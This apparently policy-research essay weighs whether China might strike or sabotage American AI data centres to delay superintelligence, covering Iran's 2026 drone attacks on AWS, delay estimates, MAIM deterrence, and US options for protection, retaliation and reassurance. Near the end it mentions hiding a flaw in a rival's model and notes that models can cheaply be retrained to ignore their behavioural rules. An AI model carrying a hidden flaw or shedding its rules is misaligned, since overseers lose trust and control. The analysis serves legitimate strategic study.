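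China could announce that its warheads were conventional. It gave the United States some notice before firing an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But a government planning a nuclear attack could make the same announcement, so Washington would have little reason to believe it.

### What destroying one site would achieve

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, a campus in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest operating AI data centre. It put the site's capacity at about 946 megawatts. The country's total capacity is harder to establish, so the table below uses three assumed totals. The last column also assumes that each site is 3% smaller than the one ranked above it.

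| Total American AI capacity | Share lost with the largest site | Sites to halve the total, if all are that large | Sites to halve the total, if sizes fall by 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gigawatts | 4.7% | 11 | 13 |
| 30 gigawatts | 3.2% | 16 | 22 |
| 40 gigawatts | 2.4% | 22 | 34 |

Losing even the largest site would remove only a few per cent of American capacity, and a site in Arizona would probably be smaller. If compute normally doubles every year and new chips keep arriving, the United States would regain its old level in two or three weeks. A new campus may hold a larger share of the country's compute than its share of electric power suggests, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

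A strike would set back the site's owner far more than the country as a whole. A company that had put half of its chips on one campus would have to rent replacements or fall behind. China could target the leading company's campus, but that company's American competitors would carry on, as they would after secret sabotage.

Money would not be much of an obstacle to rebuilding. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. At that price, replacing Colossus 2 would cost at least $47 billion. The $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI in 2026 would pay for at most 13 such replacements. These companies could probably also divert some of the chips they had already ordered to the rebuilding.

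A strike would also leave any finished model intact if copies existed elsewhere. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Companies already have copies of their released models at the many sites where they run them. They might keep an unreleased model at only one or two sites to protect it from theft, which would make it easier to destroy. A single encrypted copy stored far away would preserve the model, but the company would have fewer chips to run it on.

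### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On Sunday 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data centre reliability, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had aimed at Amazon.

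The drones started fires and damaged buildings, and the authorities cut the power. Water from the fire hoses did more damage, the Hindustan Times article reports. The attack disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. The American armed forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but they did not disclose whether the attack had affected them.

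Amazon divides each region into separate groups of data centres so that the others can take over if a fire or power cut hits one site. The attack knocked out two of the three groups in the Emirates at once, so the usual backup plans failed. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers were responsible for keeping their own copies further away. An AI company that kept every copy of a new model in one part of Arizona would be taking the same risk.

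Drones disrupted Amazon's cloud service in Bahrain again later in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Iranian state media later claimed that a cruise missile had destroyed the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. At the end of April, Amazon said its damaged cloud region in the UAE would take several months to recover, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

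That forecast was too optimistic. More than six months after the first attack, AWS had restored just five services in each country, while more than 130 in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, although it was still working on two others there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some data could not be recovered.

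Amazon helped its customers move and gave them relief on their bills. The Emirates, which usually require domestic companies to keep their data in the country, let some of them send it abroad. Officials there also discussed building data centres underground and placing drone defences nearby. OpenAI, which was to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, had still not signed a lease. But Amazon and Microsoft planned to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon has also committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026.

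The attack shows that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action for more than six months, about as long as the gap between Chinese and American models. But the American economy lost almost nothing, because Amazon could do the same work elsewhere. Repairs might also go faster in Arizona. AWS was trying to rebuild within 200 miles of Iran, where more attacks were possible, so it had reason to hesitate before installing expensive new equipment. However, AI campuses are easier targets because they are much larger than the sites Iran hit.

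Iran's example is a poor guide to whether China would take such a risk. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with the United States. It had just lost its leader, so it had much less to fear from escalation than China would in peacetime. The data centres were also in countries neighbouring Iran, and an American president would face far more pressure to retaliate for an attack on Arizona.

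### What a larger attack could delay

To slow the whole country, China would have to hit many sites. A change to the earlier formula for losing Taiwan's chips gives the delay, again assuming that compute normally doubles every year. If China destroys a share f of American compute today but new chips keep arriving, a project that would have finished in T years takes T′ years instead, where:

(2ᵀ′ − 1) ÷ 0.69 − f × T′ = (2ᵀ − 1) ÷ 0.69

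The right side is the work the project needs. The left side is the work the normal stock of chips would do by T′, minus the work the destroyed chips would have done. The table gives the delays, rounded to the nearest half month except in the first row. In the last row, China also cuts off the supply of new chips, so the stock stays at half its present size.

| What China destroys | Delay to a project six months from success | Delay to a project one year from success |
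|---|---|---|
| The largest site, 3% of compute | 4 days | 6 days |
| Half of all compute | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| Nine tenths of all compute | 6.5 months | 7 months |
| Half of all compute, plus the supply of new chips | 8.5 months | 22.5 months |

To gain the six or seven months it needs by striking data centres alone, China would have to destroy about nine tenths of American compute. If the sites total 30 gigawatts and each is 3% smaller than the next largest, China would have to hit 64 of them. Each might need several missiles, because a large campus has several buildings. An attack on that scale could look like the start of a nuclear war, but a strike small enough for Washington to recognise as limited would gain China almost no time. The DF-27 can't reach most of the sites, so China would also need a missile with a longer range.

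A researcher who simulated such attacks in more detail, using Epoch AI's data on where the chips are, also found that strikes on data centres alone had little effect. Even a country that lost 90% of its compute would soon replace most of it because so many new chips were on the way. Attacks on chip factories had a much larger effect, but only if they came early. The researcher estimates that physical attacks on compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In the simulations, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years, even if the attacker kept destroying 90% of the new compute that came into use each month.

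These results depend most on how well the United States could replace what it lost. The simulation assumes that Americans would keep building as planned, but private investors might refuse to finance new data centres, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted in Hindustan Times, compares data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." Without government funding, a small attack could cause a much longer delay than the damage alone would. The government would probably step in, because an attack over AI would leave the country with little doubt that AI was worth funding.

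The simulation also assumes that better software keeps reducing the compute needed for each advance, and that AI speeds up software research. As a result, no simulated attack delays superintelligence permanently. If software improved more slowly, hardware would matter more and the delays would be longer. But superintelligence would then probably be further away even without an attack, and China would have less reason to strike.

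How Washington allocated the surviving chips could matter as much as how many China destroyed. In one version of the simulation, the government gives nine tenths of the remaining compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the effect of an attack on both data centres and chip factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading company could have more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

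For example, suppose the leading company has 25 of America's 100 units of compute, and China destroys half of every company's share. If the US government then gives the leader nine tenths of the remaining 50 units, the leader has 45, nearly twice as much as before the attack. With that reallocation, China would have to destroy more than 72% of American compute to leave the leader worse off.

Nine tenths is probably too high. The surviving chips would differ in design and be spread across many places, and a company might need months to adapt its software to a competitor's hardware. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces would also object to losing the computers they depend on. But even if the leader got only half of the surviving compute in this example, it would have 25 units, as many as before, so China could not count on a seizure to fail. China could be surer of a lasting delay if Washington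 had already put most of the country's compute into one project, because there would be little left to seize.

China's own compute would be at risk too. If the United States has 70 units of compute to China's 10, as in the Taiwan example, and each side destroys half of the other's, the American advantage is still 7 to 1. China would have to destroy 35 units and the United States only 5, and American bombers and submarines can already strike China without nuclear weapons.

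## Whether mutual threats of sabotage would keep the peace

An attack that gained China only a little time could still matter if fear of it made Washington give up its bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed such deterrence in March 2025, calling it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They think each great power can wreck its rivals' AI projects and would do so rather than accept domination, and that this threat should deter all of them from bidding for superintelligence.

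### What MAIM claims

On this view, the United States could use superintelligence to dominate China, or it could lose control of the system, which might then threaten everyone, including America's allies. China would therefore still have a reason to stop the project even if Beijing believed an American promise to use superintelligence with restraint.

MAIM also assumes that AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defended the idea against its critics in September 2025, say that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be built underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their argument is more convincing for one company's project than for a whole country's. By the earlier estimate, strikes on data centres alone would have to destroy about nine tenths of American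 compute to gain China six or seven months.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments should explain their escalation ladder, the order in which they would move from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A rival could then back down after the milder steps. Companies should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Governments should also let each other inspect AI projects, perhaps with AI doing some of the checking, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone.

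### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast of what states will do and advice about what they should do. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford complain that the original paper blurs the two.

The paper claims that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Supporters of the idea were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that they expect MAIM to "become the default regime" as governments recognise the possibility.

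The weaker claim fits the evidence better. American and Chinese projects are already vulnerable, but there is little sign that this deters anyone. American companies openly plan to automate AI research, the step that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as grounds for sabotage, and there is no public evidence that fear of a Chinese attack has slowed them. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asks why governments have not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. The simplest answer is that they do not yet believe superintelligence is close.

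A reader could accept the forecast but reject the advice. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American victory that China does nothing to prevent. A slowdown would give researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend, but the United States would have to share the future with China.

Suppose an American policymaker values a future led by the United States at 100, a shared one at 80, and either a nuclear war or superintelligence that escapes control at 0. Suppose also that researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment in a race and an 80% chance after a slowdown. The race is worth 50 and the slowdown 64. If threats of sabotage lead either to a slowdown or to nuclear war, they are worth making as long as the risk of war is below about 22%. But if the extra time raised the chance of solving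 alignment only to 60%, the slowdown would be worth 48, and the policymaker would prefer the race even if the threats carried no risk of war.

### Striking first instead of striking back

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. But MAIM uses the threat of an attack to deter research rather than another attack. China would try to wreck the American project before it succeeded, instead of retaliating afterwards.

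Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage and the campaign ended in open war.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM works only if both can. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics make too much of the comparison with MAD. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify, and they do not expect it to last for generations.

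Wildeford and Delaney list what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to make retaliation almost certain and devastating. The weapons do not act on their own, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think most of these features are absent or doubtful in MAIM.

Some items on the list matter less than others. A commenter defending MAIM below their essay points out that an American strike on a Chinese data centre would not stop China from striking an American one, so China does not need anything like a protected nuclear force. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it, because the victim loses the project either way. They are right, but they also want mild attacks to show a rival which actions will provoke an attack. An anonymous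 attack can't do this, since the Americans would have to know that China was behind it and what had provoked it.

The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, which makes sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect this view to gain acceptance, as mutual assured destruction did, though it would have sounded absurd in 1930. But Beijing and Washington would both need to accept it before the first serious attack. Otherwise, Americans would see an explosion at a data centre as an act of war, even if China called it self-defence.

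### When China would have to act

Rehman and colleagues also objected that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each government would watch the other with near-paranoid attention, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that superintelligence would leave no trace like the radioactive dust from a nuclear test, and that people might recognise it only gradually. In 1949 American aircraft collected such dust from the first Soviet bomb, yet some senior officials still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over.

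Abecassis thinks Hendrycks's preferred threshold, fully automated AI research, comes far too late, but he also sees problems with an earlier one. AI tends to improve in many areas at once, so a model trained to program better will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. A Chinese threshold strict enough to cover dangerous research would also cover ordinary commercial products.

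Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the line need not be exact, since laws use words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. They think regular talks would let each government explain how it would respond to particular developments. But their comparison with cyberattacks has limits. A hacker who blacks out a foreign city knows he is being provocative, whereas an American company that releases a slightly better model every few months could cross a Chinese line without knowing it was there.

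Inspections would help, but Abecassis considers the argument for them circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a government can't tell when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as factories or power stations unrelated to dangerous AI. He expects states to resist such blackmail.

Mazarr doubts that a decisive moment will ever come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. If he is right, Beijing would have less reason to attack and no clear occasion to do so.

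### Whether losing the project is enough of a threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably work, because companies can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Abecassis also doubts it, because in the strategy exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI, which slowed them down but never stopped them. He concludes that a threat of delay is too weak to deter a government that thinks the whole future is at stake. To deter such a government, China would have to threaten wider punishment, which is much more dangerous.

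Delaney suggests that China could get more from a weak attack by hiding a flaw in an American model, or simply claiming to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to rely on the model in a war, and much of the military advantage it gave them would disappear. The claim would work only while the Americans could neither find a flaw nor rule one out.

Rehman and colleagues raised a more basic objection. A country that stops its programme because of a threat loses roughly what it would have lost in the attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

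Suppose ordinary AI is worth 50 to the United States and superintelligence would add 100. If the Americans hold back, they have 50. If China's sabotage would destroy only the superintelligence project, going ahead leaves them with 150 when the sabotage fails and 50 when it works. They lose nothing by trying, so the threat does not deter them. If the sabotage would also destroy the ordinary AI industry, they would have nothing when it worked. They would then hold back if the sabotage had more than a two in three chance of working.

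Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country determined to go ahead. That country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also want to threaten only the riskiest kinds of research, so a country that complied could keep the rest of its AI industry.

These costs could decide a close case. But the proposal relies on remote data centres and carefully limited attacks, which make sabotage less likely to start a war and also less painful for the victim, and therefore less of a deterrent.

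### The side that is losing has less to lose

An exchange of sabotage would not hurt both sides equally, even though MAIM is supposed to be mutual. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race and China has a 20% chance. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and each side gets 50 if neither ever builds superintelligence. Sabotage that stopped both programmes would raise China's expected result from 20 to 50 and lower the American one from 80 to 50.

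An American threat to answer sabotage by destroying Chinese AI would do little to deter China, because China's programme would probably lose the race anyway. The United States would have to threaten something else that China valued, such as its trade or its armed forces. The two countries' losses would be more equal if sabotage only caused delay. If the United States were 12 months from superintelligence and China 18, and each lost six months, China would still be six months behind, though it would have more time for diplomacy or theft.

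Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with hardly any AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. They say the measures they propose would make such a war less likely, but inspections and agreed limits would mainly reassure a government that expected to benefit from them.

The comment defending MAIM counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because theft also reduces the leader's advantage. Theft is less likely than an attack to start a war.

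### Whether the threats could balance

Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. A simple game shows where they are right and where they are wrong. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then criticise it. Their payoffs are close to those in the earlier example. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets nothing. They stress that only the order of these numbers matters, so the exact thresholds below are only illustrative.

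Now suppose a country that holds back will sabotage one that races. If the sabotage works, the racer gets 1 instead of 4 and the saboteur gets 3 instead of 0. If both race, each still gets 2.

| Chance that sabotage works | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Race | Race |
| 33% to 67% | Hold back | Race |
| Above 67% | Hold back | Hold back |

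The objection is wrong as stated, because every row has an equilibrium. But when sabotage is unreliable, the equilibrium is for both countries to race. The middle row has two equilibria, because each country does best to race if it expects the other to race and to hold back if it expects restraint. Communication and inspections matter most there, because they can change what each side expects. Sabotage has to be quite reliable before holding back is a country's best choice regardless of what the other does.

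The critics' conclusion also depends on treating the prize for winning as potentially infinite. If it were infinite, no threat could deter anyone, because even a tiny chance of winning would outweigh any finite loss. But a government that reasoned like this would also accept near-certain nuclear war for a one-in-a-billion chance of superintelligence, and no government behaves that way. If the prize is large but finite, the objection is weaker but still serious. If racing alone were worth 100 instead of 4, sabotage would have to work about 98% of the time to persuade a country to hold back when its rival was also holding back. Nothing in the record of cyberattacks or air strikes suggests that China could achieve that success rate.

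### What stability would require

Better computer security could leave missiles as China's only means of sabotage. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them without bombs. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly warn against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

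The more Chinese leaders fear defeat, the more serious this danger is. In the earlier example, an open strike was worthwhile only if the harm from defeat was above 250. If that harm were 100, perfect cyber defence would stop the sabotage and China would do nothing. If it were 300, China would prefer sabotage while it was possible, but would turn to missiles once cyber defence made it impossible.

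Leaving American laboratories easy to hack could also let in criminals and other governments. That would make it harder to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to do.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a similar arrangement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025). In their "Threat of Sabotage" regime, countries slow AI development around the world by threatening each other's projects and sometimes attacking them. They think the regime would stay stable only if governments could see clearly into each other's projects and had good opportunities to sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but they might not last.

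Threats of sabotage could stop working if, for example, developers learned to train models across many small sites or with far fewer chips, which would make projects harder to find and stop. A government that saw this coming might attack while it still could, so the danger of an attack might be greatest just before the threats lost their force.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's 42% chance of a serious attack comes from two claims: that China would expect to be disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence (70%), and that it would then delay American AI by at least six months (60%). He adds a third, that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war, which he also puts at about 60%. Multiplying all three gives about 25%:

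0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that threats and attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance should be at least 42%, because his 42% estimate for Chinese action covers only action that causes a delay of that length. The 25% is the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives way. In the other 17%, China does real damage and the United States carries on, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

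He expects the Americans to back down because voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI as well. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, he thinks Washington would probably escalate. He also worries that American hawks could make any compromise look like surrender.

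These figures assume that the United States is on course to build superintelligence alone. If the chance of that were 30%, the overall chance of a serious attack would be about 13%. The figures also leave out attacks that fail to cause a six-month delay, and threats that work without any attack.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. The first row is Delaney's and the others are invented.

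| Assumption | China expects disempowerment | China then causes a six-month delay | Washington then backs down | Serious attack | Attack, and Washington backs down | Attack, and Washington carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 70% | 60% | 60% | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| Beijing doubts that superintelligence is decisive | 30% | 60% | 60% | 18% | 11% | 7% |
| Sabotage rarely causes a long delay | 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
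| Washington is determined to continue | 70% | 60% | 30% | 42% | 13% | 29% |
| Washington is determined, and Beijing knows it | 70% | 30% | 30% | 21% | 6% | 15% |
| Every figure ten points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Every figure ten points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 56% | 39% | 17% |

His 60% for a successful Chinese attack looks too high. To cause a six-month delay, China would need a long campaign of sabotage that it probably could not hide, a very large missile attack, or a war over Taiwan begun more than a year in advance. Each is difficult or extremely risky. Something nearer 20% seems more plausible for a delay that long, although smaller attacks could be much more common.

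Delaney calls the three claims "largely independent". Their probabilities can be multiplied even if the claims are dependent, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier claims are true. But it is easy to forget this when estimating, and Delaney himself notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

Suppose the American government is equally likely to be firm or cautious, and China can tell which it faces. China causes a six-month delay 40% of the time against a firm government, which backs down after 20% of those attacks. It does so 80% of the time against a cautious government, which always backs down. The rates of delay and of backing down still average 60% each across the two governments. But most attacks now target the government that will back down, so the chance that China attacks and Washington backs down rises from 25% to about 31%,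 while the chance that China attacks and Washington carries on falls from 17% to 11%. This benefit would disappear if China could not tell the two governments apart.

The American decision whether to race depends on the same expectations. Delaney points out that if Washington thought China would probably attack and the United States would then have to back down, its best policy might be not to race, or at least not openly. A secret project could avoid an early attack, but if Chinese spies found it, Beijing would have good reason to think the Americans were trying to win before anyone could stop them.

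## What the United States could do to make an attack less likely

Chinese leaders would have reason to attack only if they thought that an attack would work, that they could bear the consequences, and that holding back would be worse. Washington can try to change any of these beliefs. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues sorts the options into three strategies: protecting AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring or rewarding the rival. In the test used earlier, (q₀ − q₁) × L > C, protection narrows the gap between q₀ and q₁, threats raise C, and reassurance lowers q₀ or L.

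### Protecting the projects

Air defences and security software can stop an attack, and decoys can make it miss. Stronger buildings limit the damage. Spare computing capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries, lets the work continue elsewhere.

Protection doesn't depend on China believing a promise or a threat. Beijing may doubt that an American president would retaliate, but destroying one site achieves little if the company has copies of its model at three others.

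Duplicate sites are expensive and strict security slows research. The United States has to accept these drawbacks in advance, even if China never meant to attack. Companies that fear losing the race by a few months will resist both measures, and Mueller notes that the government has limited influence over them.

Protection can also fail at a single weak point, so Mueller recommends serious red teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and look for weaknesses the defenders have missed. Timing matters too, because if Washington announced that its data centres would be safe in two years, a Chinese leader already considering an attack would have a reason to act before then.

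Mueller also includes striking first at China's means of attack, for example by disabling its hackers' servers, but that could start the war Washington wanted to avoid.

### Threatening to retaliate

Threats look cheaper, because the United States already maintains armed forces designed to fight China. The difficulty is getting Beijing to believe them.

Retaliation in kind is the easiest threat to believe, but it may not deter a country that is losing. Mueller compares such a country to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Washington could instead threaten China's trade or navy. But the further a threat goes beyond the original attack, the more Beijing may doubt that Washington would carry it out.

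Threats are most likely to deter a large missile attack, which China could neither hide nor pass off as minor, and least likely to deter small or deniable sabotage. Suppose China would gain 10 units from sabotage and lose 50 if the United States retaliated. If investigators have a 20% chance of tracing the sabotage to China, and Washington would then retaliate half the time, China's expected loss is 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 units. This is less than the 10 it would gain, so it goes ahead.

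Doubling the punishment from 50 to 100 would raise the expected punishment from 5 to 10. But a harsher response is riskier for the United States, and if that risk halved the chance of Washington carrying it out, the expected punishment would fall back to 5. A 50% chance of tracing the attack would raise the expected punishment to 12.5 without a harsher threat. Spending on investigators may therefore deter sabotage better than spending on missiles.

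Washington could also announce exactly which attacks it would retaliate against. This would make the threat easier to believe, but it would also show China which attacks it could make without retaliation. Mueller adds that over the past decade, American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats.

### Reassuring and rewarding China

Protection and threats do not make losing the race more acceptable to China. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the peace on offer was worse than a war they would probably lose. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way.

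The United States could offer joint research, technology exchanges between companies, or more openness about its plans. Mueller suggests that even an international project without China might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain Washington.

The drawback is that some of these rewards would make China stronger. They also work only if Beijing trusts Washington to keep providing them. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides behave well, so that each has something to lose by breaking the deal. A steady supply of chips would do this better than one large delivery.

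A country's reputation also changes slowly, and rivals pay more attention to its actions than its statements. If an American official promised restraint in the same week that the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips, Beijing would probably give more weight to the new rules than to the promise.

### Where the strategies conflict

The United States cannot make its AI projects as secure as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure China. If China could wreck an American project, it could punish the United States for breaking a promise, but it could also attack when the United States had broken none. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make its projects vulnerable on purpose. American AI is spread over many sites, and most of it belongs to private companies that would not want to be exposed.

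Choosing where to build data centres involves a similar trade-off. Supporters of MAIM want them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A government that relied on threats of retaliation might prefer them near cities, because heavy casualties would make retaliation more likely and the threat more credible. Sharing technology can make a rival less hostile but better able to attack, and forces that can retaliate can usually also strike first.

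Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without hurting the others. Spare capacity, hardened sites and better ways to trace an attack do little to help the United States attack anyone. But they might still alarm a Chinese leader who thought superintelligence itself was the threat, because they would make it harder for China to stop its development by attacking data centres.

Mueller also advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. This would cost almost nothing and would address the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash found most dangerous. But the government has little influence on this debate compared with AI companies, which attract investors by making large claims.

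### Getting through the transition whoever is ahead

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a whole strategy based on resilience. The word "rideout" recalls the Cold War idea that a country whose nuclear weapons can ride out an attack doesn't have to launch them at the first warning, so a false alarm is less likely to start a war.

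They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' new military uses of AI. They want the country to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, and to keep as many options open as possible. They do not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

An American government that expected to survive a Chinese breakthrough would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres. Making the United States more resilient would do less to reassure Chinese leaders who were losing the race, because they would feel equally safe only if China could survive an American breakthrough. China would depend heavily on its nuclear weapons for that. The United States may therefore benefit from leaving China confident in its nuclear deterrent, even though American planners would normally prefer to weaken it.

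Resilience is also central to Resilient Equilibrium, the alternative to MAIM that Michael Mazarr proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He combines resilience with good intelligence about Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress. The two governments could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon.

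Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. China would also give up more than the United States in a mutual promise not to attack, because the United States, being ahead, hardly needs that option, while an attack might be China's last chance to stop an American superintelligence. Mazarr worries less about this imbalance because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. But he admits that a single sudden advance that threatened either side with strategic defeat could change how leaders think.

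### Showing that the United States would not destroy China

Even if the United States promised to leave Chinese data centres alone, China would not know what the United States planned to do with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" (destroy) a rival state, even if a decisive lead made that easy.

They see two main reasons why China might not believe an American promise. The first is a form of the commitment problem, in which a penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little once it had superintelligence. The second is that American intentions could change. A president who made the promise sincerely might lose an election, or might find domination more tempting once it became easy.

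Spending money to prove good intentions wouldn't help. Suppose avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 30 units to an American government that would leave China alone. A government that secretly planned to dominate China would gain the same 30, plus another 100 from domination later. If the peaceful government spent 20 to prove its intentions, the aggressive one would willingly spend 20 too, so China couldn't tell which one it faced.

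A penalty for breaking the promise would be more informative, but in this example it would have to be larger than 100. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

Patell and Guest go through many possible measures. The table gives a rough assessment of the main ones.

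| Measure | What China could check | Would it still bind after a decisive lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing officials known for restraint | Their records | Weakly, since they could change their minds or leave |
| Giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | The law, but not every secret operation | Weakly, since a president could ignore the law or Congress could agree to attack |
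| Training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | The published rules, but not whether every model follows them | Only if nobody could remove the rules |
| Keeping American chips in a country that could seize them | The number of chips and where they are | Only if the chips were still valuable and the United States could not take them back |
| Building weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The weapons, if inspectors could examine them closely | Yes for those weapons, but the United States could build others |
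| Automatically destroying or locking American assets after an American first strike | The mechanism, if inspectors could examine it | Only if the United States could not disable it |

New laws are among the most practical of these measures, but they might not restrain a president. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without the approval of Congress. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required a president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike by AI weapons, which could take less time and involve no soldiers.

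Rules for AI models would be harder to check. Developers already publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and they could add a principle against helping to destroy another state. But models don't always follow such rules, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply retrain it to ignore them. China would also have to make sure the United States had no secret models, which might mean tracking much of American compute. Even a model that followed the rule could do harmless-looking research that someone else turned into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the rule.

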